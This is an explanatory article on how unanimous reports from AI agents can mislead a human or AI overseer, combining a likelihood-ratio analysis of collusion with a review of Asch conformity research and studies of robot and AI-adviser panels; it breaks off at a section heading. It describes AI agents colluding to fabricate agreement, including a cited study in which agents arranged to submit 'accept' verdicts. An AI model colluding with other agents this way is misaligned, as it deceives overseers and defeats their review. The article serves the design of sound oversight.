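# Fabricated agreement among colluding AI agents and how it can mislead an overseer

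## When agreement among AI agents is evidence and when it is not

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Companies run them in teams, and often have some agents check the work of others. Anyone who relies on such a team has to decide how strongly its agreement counts as evidence. The agents may agree because each looked and found the same thing. They may also agree because they share a blind spot, or because they have coordinated on an answer and would give it whether or not it is true.

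Suppose five AI agents read a proposed change to a bank's payment software, and each tells a reviewer that the change is safe. The reviewer has no time to read the code line by line and must decide largely on the agents' word. Similar arrangements exist. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes a team of agents that searches each code change for bugs in parallel. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs it on nearly every change its own engineers propose and leaves approval to a human. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of bug, and a further step tests the bugs they report against the actual behaviour of the code. If the team finds nothing, the reviewer sees a notice to that effect. The testing step screens out false alarms but can't catch a bug that every agent missed,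 because it checks only the bugs they report.

The overseer is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept agents' work or reports. Many writers say "monitor" or "reviewer" instead.

### Three causes of the same five reports

In the best case, each of the five agents judged the code independently, and the mistakes it tends to make are unrelated to those of the other four. Their agreement is then strong evidence because of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) restates for AI agents. If voters are each right more than half the time, and their successes are independent of one another, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

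AI agents easily break the independence condition. Correlated error occurs when honest agents make the same mistake because they share a model, training data or sources. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), an account of a search for software flaws with teams of AI agents, reports that three agents examining wolfSSL, a cryptography library, read the same specification and adopted the same wrong byte order. A more senior agent that started without their context caught the error. In another search, the agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, as impractical to trigger. An agent with a different assignment then showed that triggering it was practical, and the flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports rates for medical questions. On three benchmarks, between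 13% and 22% of the unanimous AI answers were wrong, and on a fourth, with questions at the limit of expert knowledge, 79% were wrong.

Agents can come to share an error in two ways, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls structural and dynamic. Agents that run on the same model may fail alike without communicating. Agents that can see one another's answers may also drift towards the group's apparent view, and each one that does so adds to the pressure on the rest. Adding more agents does little to fix either problem. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that anyone can set up many agents on one source of data, in which case their number has no bearing on accuracy. Even separate models are not fully independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5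 independent ones.

When agents all make the same error, an overseer can mistake their agreement for success. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, illustrates this with five agents that screen payments for fraud using the same underlying model. Fraudsters find a wording that the model consistently misreads. All five agents let the payments through, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

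Agents collude when they coordinate toward an end that the overseer has not approved and would reject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) follows economists in separating explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not, and adds that it may be hard to speak of simpler systems as intending to collude. Tacit collusion between two copies of a model can therefore look much like correlated error from outside. The difference is that honest agents with a shared blind spot would have reported the flaw if they had seen it, while colluding agents would still have said "safe".

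Agreement is fabricated when agents present it as independent judgment but would have agreed whatever the truth was. It can come from collusion or from a script. The psychologist Solomon Asch, for example, scripted it by having accomplices give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Experiments of this kind measure how fabricated agreement affects whoever faces it, but they cannot show whether AI agents would produce it unprompted.

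### What the reports are worth

The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. An overseer multiplies the odds they held before the report by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If they thought a change was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a report that it is safe with a ratio of 4 should move them to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that it is safe.

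Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, whether a change is safe or unsafe. It says "safe" for about 80% of safe changes and 20% of unsafe ones, so a single "safe" report is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the change is safe. For five independent agents, the probabilities multiply. All five say "safe" with probability 0.8^5, about 33%, if the change is safe, and 0.2^5, about 0.03%, if it is unsafe. Their agreement is therefore 4^5 = 1,024 times as likely if the change is safe, which is enough to raise an overseer's confidence that it is safe from 50% to 99.9%.

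Five perfect copies of one agent provide far less evidence than five independent agents. Four of the copies always repeat the first, so five "safe" reports are exactly as probable as one, and the likelihood ratio stays at 4. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one. Five agents that are certain to collude on "safe" give a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would report "safe" whether or not the change is safe.

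An overseer seldom knows which of these groups has sent the reports. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole group colludes and would say "safe" regardless, and a 95% chance that its members are honest and independent. The ratio for n unanimous agents is then:

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^n) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^n)

The numerator is the probability of n "safe" reports when the change is safe, and the denominator is the probability of the same reports when it is unsafe. In each, the 0.05 comes from collusion and the rest from honest agreement. The last two columns of the table assume the overseer initially thought the change was equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

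| Agents, all reporting "safe" | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of collusion | Probability that the change is safe | Probability that the group colludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.2 | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3.0 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.2 | 55% | 90% |

Suppose honest agents judge independently and are each wrong one time in five. A 5% chance that the agents are colluding cuts the likelihood ratio for five "safe" reports from 1,024 to about 7, and beyond three agents every further "safe" weakens the case that the change is safe. Five honest agents would so rarely all call an unsafe change safe that nearly all such agreement comes from colluders, and adding a sixth agent cannot make it much rarer. But honest agents also become less likely to agree that a safe change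 is safe as their number grows. Twenty of them would all agree only about 1% of the time, so an overseer who sees twenty identical reports should consider collusion the more likely explanation.

The 5% chance of collusion also limits the ratio to 1 / 0.05 = 20, however many agents there are, even if honest agents never made a mistake. Shared error lowers the ratio less at the same probability. If the 5% were instead the chance that the agents are copies of one honest agent, five unanimous reports would have a ratio of about 34. With larger groups, the ratio would fall towards 4, the ratio for a single agent's report, whereas with collusion it falls towards 1.

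A dissenting vote can strengthen the evidence for the majority's answer. If four agents say "safe" and one says "unsafe", the dissent rules out a group whose members all say "safe" regardless of the facts. Four honest votes against one give a likelihood ratio of 4^3 = 64 in favor of "safe", about nine times the ratio for five unanimous votes. This holds only if colluders never dissent.

### "Too good to be true"

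The same mathematics applies outside AI. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines repeated measurements when there is a small chance of a hidden failure state that makes them come out the same way whatever the facts. In its simplest example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot dug up in Britain is made of British clay. The test errs 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose methods make the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the clay came from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row, then falls towards 50% with further positives, because the unusual workshop becomes the better explanation.

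They then analysed police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with staged crimes. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Suppose the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased. The probability of guilt then peaks below 95% after three unanimous identifications, and falls to about 52% after thirteen. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence of guilt than three.

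Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in the Talmud. Under one passage, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquits a defendant whom its judges unanimously find guilty. In their model of a court of 23, the rule is sensible because the probability of guilt falls as the guilty votes approach unanimity. They concede that judges who talk to one another are not independent and that the model's exact probability curves are unlikely to be right.

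In *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a blogger on a Columbia University statistics site called the paper's conclusions mostly reasonable "if a bit exaggerated", noted that the paper contains no data on police line-ups, and suspected that the result depends heavily on an assumption of independence. This is a fair criticism of applying the figures to real police work, but it does not show an error in the derivation. One reader of the post added that witnesses can err together without anyone doing anything wrong, because a single conspicuous feature, such as blond hair, can mislead them all. This point also applies to AI agents.

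The effect depends on honest agents sometimes disagreeing. If each were right 99% of the time, the 5% chance of collusion would give a ratio of about 19 for three unanimous agents and still 16.5 for twenty, because honest agents that accurate usually agree. Unanimity about an easy question is therefore no cause for alarm. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* similarly advises treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations.

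The formula also assumes that collusion is equally likely over safe and unsafe changes, which is probably too generous, since agents have more reason to collude when there is something to hide. Gunn and colleagues considered a similar case with their pots. If 80% of the odd workshop's pots were British, the probability that a pot was British would settle at 80% instead of 50% after a long run of positives, because coming from that workshop would itself be evidence of British origin. In the code review, collusion would instead be evidence that the change is unsafe. If the 5% applied only to unsafe changes, ten unanimous "safe" reports would have a ratio of about 2, and twenty would have a ratio of 0.23, which is evidence against the change by more than four to one.

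They suggest that a rule such as "accept when enough measurements agree" may need an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. They also acknowledge that an upper limit would reject some genuine agreement.

### How agreement acts on an overseer

The calculation shows how much agreement should move an overseer. Psychologists who study how much it actually moves people distinguish two kinds of influence, following definitions that Deutsch and Gerard proposed in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence, also called social proof, means following others because one takes their answers as evidence of what is true, as when a reviewer accepts the code change because five agents have probably checked it properly. Normative influence means following others to fit in or avoid disapproval, as when a reviewer accepts the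 change to avoid being the only obstacle. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two commonly occur together. Only informational influence has a correct size, given by the likelihood ratio, because a wish to fit in is not evidence about the code.

An authority cue is a sign of rank or expertise attached to a message, such as "team leader". It can give one of the five reports more weight than the others. The extra weight is justified only to the extent that agents with such titles are more accurate, and a colluding agent can have a title too.

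In psychology, *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) used that name for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their own responses. This differs from the problem facing the reviewer of the code change, who has been told what the agents think and has to work out why they all say it.

People do not reliably distinguish agreement among independent sources from repetition of a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic articles that cited four different experts. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence in the economy was 15 points higher in the first group than in the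 third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. Inattention does not explain the result, since the second group could pick out the names of the experts they had read about.

Later work makes the finding less secure. FORRT's replication register, under *The Illusion of Consensus*, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2023, which failed. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The posts cited either the same expert throughout or a new one each time. Over the first four posts, the two versions raised confidence about equally. After that, confidence kept rising only for readers who saw a new expert each time. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, gave a similar pattern. So people do discount repetition, but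 only after about four posts, and a panel of five agents is close to that number. These readers could also see the same name recurring, whereas the reports of five colluding agents may show no sign of a common origin.

Experiments on AI agents still need to establish whether agreement among agents sways overseers, human or AI, more than its likelihood ratio warrants, and whether agents produce such agreement by colluding. The 5% in the calculation was an assumption, but the rate for real agents is not zero. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents arranged with each other to submit "accept" verdicts. How much an overseer should discount five reports that a change is safe depends on how often agents do this and whether they do it when nobody has set up the conditions for it.

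## Asch's conformity experiments and their replications

In the 1950s Solomon Asch measured how people respond to fabricated agreement that they can see is wrong. Other psychologists have since run versions of his experiment more than a hundred times. Judging the answer was easier for Asch's subjects than for most overseers because they could see the correct answer, but disagreeing was harder because they had to contradict the group aloud and in person.

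### The line-judgment task

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full procedure. A male college student came to a classroom for what he believed was a test of visual judgment. The others, usually seven to nine students, had rehearsed their answers. The experimenter put up two cards, one showing a single vertical line and the other showing three lines of different lengths, one of which matched it. Each person in turn called out the number of the matching line. The real subject sat where he would answer next to last.

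The group did this 18 times. On six trials, including the first two, the accomplices answered correctly, which Asch hoped would make them seem trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They did not argue or feign surprise when the subject disagreed, and the experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

As a control, 37 other students judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. They erred on 0.7% of critical trials, and 35 of them made no mistakes. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority erred on 36.8%. This figure includes wrong answers that differed from the group's. When the accomplices chose the worst of the three lines, about a fifth of the subjects' errors were compromises in which they chose the line in between.

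The 123 subjects differed widely. On the critical trials, 29 of them (24%) never gave a wrong answer, slightly more than a quarter gave eight or more, and six were wrong on all twelve. Longer exposure changed little. When Asch gave 19 other students 36 critical trials, they erred on 37.6% of them, and most kept responding as they had at the start.

Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that some of those who yielded most had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others were trying to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves, which is closer to normative influence. Many gave the group's answer even though they suspected correlated error, thinking that the others were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion.

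Few subjects suspected collusion. When one did, Asch stopped the session and discarded the results, so his figures describe people who had not guessed that the agreement was fabricated. Yielding was more reasonable for these people than it looks. If everyone in the room is right more than 99% of the time and judges independently, seven matching answers are far stronger evidence than one person's eyesight. Deutsch and Gerard remark that a subject with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on such a group. This reasoning fails in Asch's experiments because the other group members were not judging independently.

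### The size of the majority and the effect of dissent

Asch varied the number of accomplices from one to fifteen:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on critical trials | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Three opponents had nearly the full effect. Conformity showed no clear change with larger groups, although a larger group should be more persuasive if its members judge independently and less persuasive if they may be colluding. This levelling-off is less certain than the table suggests. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled the results of many such experiments and found more conformity with larger majorities, and in the American data a straight line fitted about as well as curves that flatten. Either way, a small group of colluding agents could be enough to sway an overseer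 who responds as these students did.

Asch's subjects erred only a quarter as often when one other person in the group gave correct answers as when they faced a unanimous majority. This ally was either a second unsuspecting subject or an accomplice told to answer truthfully. Subjects felt warmly towards the ally but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

A dissenter reduced conformity even when the dissenter was also wrong. In one variation the accomplices chose the moderately wrong line while a dissenter chose the worst one, and the subjects' errors fell to 9%. When the accomplices chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the moderately wrong one, the majority's effect fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. So hearing any disagreement made subjects somewhat more independent, and the dissenter's answer influenced which mistakes they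 made.

In another variation, an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. After the ally switched, the subjects' errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. Similarly, an AI agent that objects and later withdraws its objection may leave an overseer as exposed as if it had never objected, even if the other agents gave it no good reason to change its mind.

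### Fitting in or believing the group

To reduce the pressure of speaking in public, Asch had 14 subjects write their answers while the accomplices continued to speak aloud. The error rate fell to 12.5%, and no subject gave the majority's most extreme answers. Asch thought the difference was clear from inspection, although the group was too small to establish it statistically. The answers were not fully private, since all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

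Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence more thoroughly, with 101 students at New York University. Some sat face to face with three accomplices, as in Asch's procedure. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while watching lights that supposedly showed the choices of three other people but were controlled by the experimenters. Each subject completed two series, each with 12 critical trials. The lines stayed in view during one series, and in the other the experimenter removed them before anyone answered.

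Subjects made an average of 7.08 errors out of a possible 24 in the direction of the group when they sat face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people still follow others as a source of information when there is little social pressure to do so. The 5.92 figure probably overstates this informational influence, because many subjects behind the partitions had not realised that nobody could identify their answers.

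A third condition showed how easily normative influence can return. Subjects behind the partitions learned that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Although the prize was for accuracy, errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Seven of the 15 subjects said, without prompting, that they had felt obligated to the others. This is a concern when an overseer is on the same team as those whose work they judge and shares in its rewards.

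Bond and Smith found no significant effect of privacy in their pooled data, but only 14 of their 133 experiments hid the subject's answer from the majority, and those 14 also differed from the rest in other ways. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence, and several of them show an effect. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists two later experiments in which students conformed more in public than in private, one using a computer version of Asch's task and the other on opinions about torture. Privacy therefore probably reduces conformity, but the results from subjects behind the partitions give no reason to expect privacy to eliminate it.

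### The replication record

Bond and Smith analysed 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants in total. On average, subjects gave wrong answers on 29% of critical trials, but the rate in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The average was 25% in the strict replications, which used Asch's own lines and live accomplices. Franzen and Mader (2023) count 44 of these in *The power of social influence*. Asch's 36.8% is above both averages. Conformity in the American experiments had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures emphasise the group over the individual.

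Some attempts to replicate Asch's result failed. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce the effect with British students around 1980 and called Asch's result a "child of its time". Lalancette and Standing found no conformity among Canadian students in 1990, though they used a variant of the task. But other experiments with students in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal during the 1980s and 1990s found conformity rates comparable to Asch's. Some of this variation is due to chance. Bond and Smith estimated that the error rate in Asch's earliest series was uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so even an exact repetition could have produced a noticeably different result. Chance is a poor explanation for the complete failures, though, which suggest that subjects in some experiments may have seen through the deception.

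Franzen and Mader ran one of the largest recent replications, with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five accomplices and judged ten sets of lines, and the accomplices gave wrong answers on six of them. When subjects were not paid for correct answers, 33% of their answers on those six were wrong, with rates on individual trials ranging from 10% to 47%. Seven subjects failed an attention check or saw through the experiment, and an eighth was excluded because of a questionnaire answer. Excluding these eight did not affect the results, nor did excluding another 24 who had guessed that the study was about group pressure.

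The same subjects then answered yes or no to five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72% said yes after hearing the accomplices say yes, and 29% said yes after hearing them say no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38%, but it is not comparable with the 33% for lines, which counts wrong answers. Political opinions have no wrong answers, and every subject heard a group first, so the 38 points are the difference between hearing a group say yes and hearing one say no. The effect of one unanimous group, compared with no group, could be about half as large. That is still substantial, and it matters because many of an overseer's decisions are more like these judgments than like measuring a line.

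Conformity also depends on who makes up the majority. Experiments by Abrams and colleagues in 1990, among others, support the prediction that people conform more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Bond and Smith found the same pattern across the American experiments, but it was no longer significant once they added other countries and accounted for cultural values. In 2019 Ušto and colleagues found the pattern again among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. If human overseers regard AI agents as outsiders, the agents' agreement may influence them less than agreement among human colleagues would. Researchers have tested this possibility directly with robots and AI advisers.

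### Paying for correct answers

Asch's subjects lost nothing by being wrong, so they may have gone along with the group because the answer did not matter to them. Franzen and Mader tested this by offering about half of their subjects one Swiss franc for each correct line judgment. The error rate was 33% without the payment and 25% with it. The payment was small, and the experiment did not show what a larger one would do.

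Earlier experiments summarised by Franzen and Mader disagree on whether rewarding correct answers reduces conformity. Baron and colleagues gave 90 people two eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two accomplices who agreed on wrong answers. Some subjects could win $20 by finishing among the most accurate 12%. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and paid between nothing and $3 for a correct response. Higher payment made people choose the popular answer more often. Fujita and Mori found that conformity disappeared when they rewarded subjects individually, but they had only ten subjects in that condition.

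These results can be partly reconciled. Someone who badly wants to be right will rely on the best evidence available, which is usually their own perception when the task is easy but may be other people's answers when it is hard. This explains both of Baron's results and fits the trivia experiment, where the popular answer was often likely to be more reliable than a guess. It does not explain Andersson and colleagues' finding that individual payment reduced conformity in predictions of stock prices, which are hard to make. Several of the studies were also small, including Baron's, which divided 90 subjects among four conditions.

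Raising the stakes for an overseer is therefore an unreliable safeguard. When mistakes have more serious consequences, an overseer who can check a claim directly will probably check it more carefully, but one who can't may rely even more on the agents' agreement to try to be right. If that agreement is fabricated, relying on it more makes the overseer more likely to be wrong.

### How much people resisted

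Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, objects to how social psychology presents Asch's work. He argues that publishers, journalists and teachers favour findings that show people in a bad light. In discussing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, he describes staging and selective reporting, but his complaint about Asch concerns only emphasis. He points out that roughly 68% of answers on critical trials were independent and a notable minority of subjects never conformed, yet the usual lesson is that people conform.

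The 68% is the share of answers that were correct, not the share of Asch's subjects who resisted the group. In the 1956 data, about three quarters of subjects gave at least one wrong answer and 95% contradicted the group at least once, so most did both.

Lönnqvist is right on the main point, and Asch would have agreed. Asch's monograph states that most answers were independent of the majority, and his 1955 article warns against overly pessimistic conclusions. Lönnqvist's evidence about textbooks is weaker because it measures how much space they give each topic, not how they describe Asch's results. He counted pages in three introductory textbooks and found that topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression took up about four times as much space as helping and cooperation.

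His objection that most people resist most of the time also matters less for oversight than for a theory of human nature, because someone designing a review process is more concerned with how much a unanimous group raises the error rate. In Asch's experiment, the group raised it from under 1% among people answering alone to 36.8%. Even at the 25% rate found in the strict replications, a reviewer who was reliable alone would approve one in four bad changes that the group called safe.

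### An overseer who reads reports alone

Asch's subjects faced the group in person, whereas an overseer of AI agents reads their reports. The closest equivalent would be an experiment in which subjects only learn what a group had answered earlier. Asch proposed such experiments as a next step, but Bond and Smith excluded them from their analysis, so the averages above do not cover them. An experiment by Cinnirella and Green, which Capuano and Chekroun list, comes closer. Its 71 students in Britain conformed less when they dealt with the group through a computer than when they met it face to face, but more than a control group did. An overseer who works alone should therefore be less exposed to normative influence, but informational influence remains.

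Conformity probably becomes stronger as the truth gets harder to see. In one variation, Asch had 18 subjects compare just two lines while the group misjudged which was longer. Subjects answered wrongly 25.7% of the time when the lines differed by three quarters of an inch and 56.7% of the time when they differed by a quarter of an inch. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects likewise made somewhat more errors when they judged lines from memory. Subtle flaws in a long code change are much harder to see than a quarter-inch difference, which suggests that Asch's main figure may underestimate the danger for a code reviewer, even if no one else is in the room.

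A formal duty to doubt could instead help an overseer resist a majority. In interviews, some of Asch's independent subjects said they had come to believe the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw because they felt obliged to, which is how an overseer should behave. But Asch did not assign that duty to anyone, so the interviews cannot show that assigning it works. He did test a weaker measure, telling 11 subjects that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which of their answers were wrong. They erred on 36.7% of critical trials, almost exactly the usual rate. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed with so few subjects, but the result does not support the idea that expecting a later audit keeps a reviewer independent. Asch thought a more specific warning might work better, such as telling subjects that majorities are not always right, but he left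 this for others to test.

Having people record their own judgment first was the most effective measure in these early experiments. Deutsch and Gerard asked some subjects to write each answer on an unsigned sheet before they learned what the others had chosen, and the subjects threw the sheets away afterwards. Average errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67 face to face, and from 5.92 to 1.37 behind the partitions. When subjects behind the partitions wrote on a pad and erased each answer after the trial, the average was 3.90, so part of the benefit seems to come from leaving a lasting record. A reviewer of AI agents' work could likewise write down a verdict before opening the agents' reports. But the reviewer would first have to examine the work closely enough to reach a verdict, and many overseers rely on agents because they don't have time to do that.

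## One person advised by several AI agents

Agreement among machines may be less persuasive than agreement among people, for instance because an overseer doubts that five programs count as five separate opinions. Researchers looked for this difference first with robots, and later with chatbots and panels of AI advisers.

### Robots as the majority

The earliest tests suggested that adults do not conform to machines. In *A peer pressure experiment* (2014), Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues replaced Asch's accomplices with four small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in certain rounds. Some rounds used Asch's line-comparison task and others tested verb tenses. Subjects conformed to a group of human actors but not significantly to the robots.

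Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found the same split in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). On the line task, adults conformed to human peers but resisted a group of robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. The samples were small, with 60 adults and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, 43 children. Vollmer suggested to the journalist Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine.

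Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) got a different result in *Humans Conform to Robots*, using a task with no obvious right answer. Thirty people played a picture game with three snowman-shaped toy robots. In each of 20 rounds, they heard a word such as "irony" and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. Players could then change their choice, and half of them first saw how many votes each drawing had, without names. In six rounds, the robots all picked a plausible drawing that the player had not chosen. Players who saw the votes switched to the robots' drawing in 29% of those rounds, whereas players who could not see them changed their answers in 6%. The 29% is not directly comparable to Asch's 37%, because Asch counted wrong answers and the robots' drawing was the correct one in half of the six rounds.

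The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the line task, adults could see that the robots were wrong and had no special reason to trust a robot's eyesight. In the picture game, players usually couldn't tell whether the robots were wrong. The one exception fits this explanation. For the word "control", all the players chose the same drawing, and none of them gave it up when the robots disagreed. When Salomons and colleagues asked players why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the votes cited the robots' intelligence or numbers. None cited peer pressure, although as a group they reported feeling more of it than the other players did. The robots' influence therefore seems to have been mostly informational.

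Switching also depended on the robots' record, which players could judge because the game announced the correct drawing after every round. After a switch that turned out to be right, players switched again in 55% of the next test rounds, compared with 29% after a switch that turned out to be wrong. These figures are rough because there were only 15 players. An overseer seldom learns so quickly whether an approved code change was sound, and so would have fewer chances to lose trust in a colluding group.

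### Panels of advisers that are usually right

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, put people in a position closer to an overseer's. Their 348 participants, from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks:

- Income: did a person described in US census data from around 1994 earn more than $50,000 a year?
- Recidivism: did a defendant in Florida reoffend within two years?
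- Dating: did someone at a speed-dating event want to meet a partner again?

Participants made a prediction, read the advice of one AI adviser after another, and then made a final prediction. Before any advice they were right 64% of the time.

In the main experiment, 260 of them had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that makes a prediction from the answers to a series of questions about the case. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, but the trees were wrong on different cases. A language model turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation.

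Three advisers helped a little more than one in the income and dating tasks. Average accuracy in the income task rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy in the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference in the recidivism task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. If the advisers' errors had been unrelated, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and the achievable accuracy was lower.

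Unanimity had a much larger effect than panel size. A harmful revision is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing others' answers. The first two columns of figures show how often people with three advisers avoided a harmful revision when the majority was wrong. The last two show how often people who started out wrong switched to the majority's answer when it was correct.

| Task | Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct answer, one adviser dissenting | Moved to a correct answer, panel unanimous | Moved to a correct answer, one adviser dissenting |
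|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Recidivism | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer, as an ally did for Asch's subjects, but also less willing to accept a correction. In the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel deferred to it 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. With one dissenter, those rates fell to 46% and 40%. So the dissenter roughly halved people's deference without making them much better at telling a right panel from a wrong one. In the other two tasks, people deferred to a unanimous panel slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. These are averages of individual rates that varied widely, so the small differences mean little, but they give no sign that people could detect a mistaken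 consensus.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, unanimity arose wherever the trees happened to agree, which they tended to do on easier cases, so it was not randomly assigned. A case that misleads all three trees is unusual, such as a well-educated, mid-career manager who earned little. Someone who had judged that case correctly may have been guessing, and might have been easy to sway even if one adviser had dissented. Part of the gap between 21% and 60% could therefore be due to the cases rather than the dissent.

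Following a unanimous panel was also often reasonable. Suppose that both answers are initially equally likely, and that the advisers' errors are independent of one another and of the participant's. If three advisers who are each right 70% of the time all contradict a participant who is right 64% of the time, there is an 88% chance that the advisers are right. If one of them sides with the participant, the chance that the other two are right is only 57%, and it hardly matters whom the participant follows. People should therefore defer more to a unanimous panel than to a divided one, as these participants did.

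Whether this helped depended on the task. In the recidivism and dating tasks, people with three advisers became more accurate on unanimous cases after seeing the advice. In the income task they did not improve significantly, although those who had disagreed with the panel switched to its answer 84% of the time. They probably switched from right to wrong answers almost as often as from wrong to right, in which case the panel's agreement was much weaker evidence than the calculation for independent advisers implies. All these advisers were honest. If they had fabricated their agreement, the same readiness to switch would have done harm with no benefit on average to offset it.

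With five advisers, people in the income task kept a correct answer 20% of the time when the whole panel disagreed with them, 51% with one dissenter on the panel and 68% with two. The figures were 58%, 50% and 84% in the recidivism task, and 44%, 62% and 67% in the dating task. Only the difference between no dissenters and two in the income task was statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that one dissenter in five made people switch less often overall. When people disagreed with the majority, one dissenter reduced how often they adopted its answer from 67% to 38% in the recidivism task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task.

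When the five advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve in any task, and confidence fell significantly in two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. A three-to-two split is also weak evidence because the majority is only one vote, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since a two-to-one split has the same majority and accuracy improved after it in every task. The cases that split the five advisers most evenly may also have been the hardest. Participants reported being no more confused by the AI with five advisers than with one, although they were rating the whole session and not just the close splits.

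A follow-up with the remaining 88 participants gave the three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone. This changed neither accuracy nor reliance on the panel. The result suggests that fitting in with the advisers was not an important motive, because making them seem more like people should probably have strengthened it.

### The same arguments from more agents

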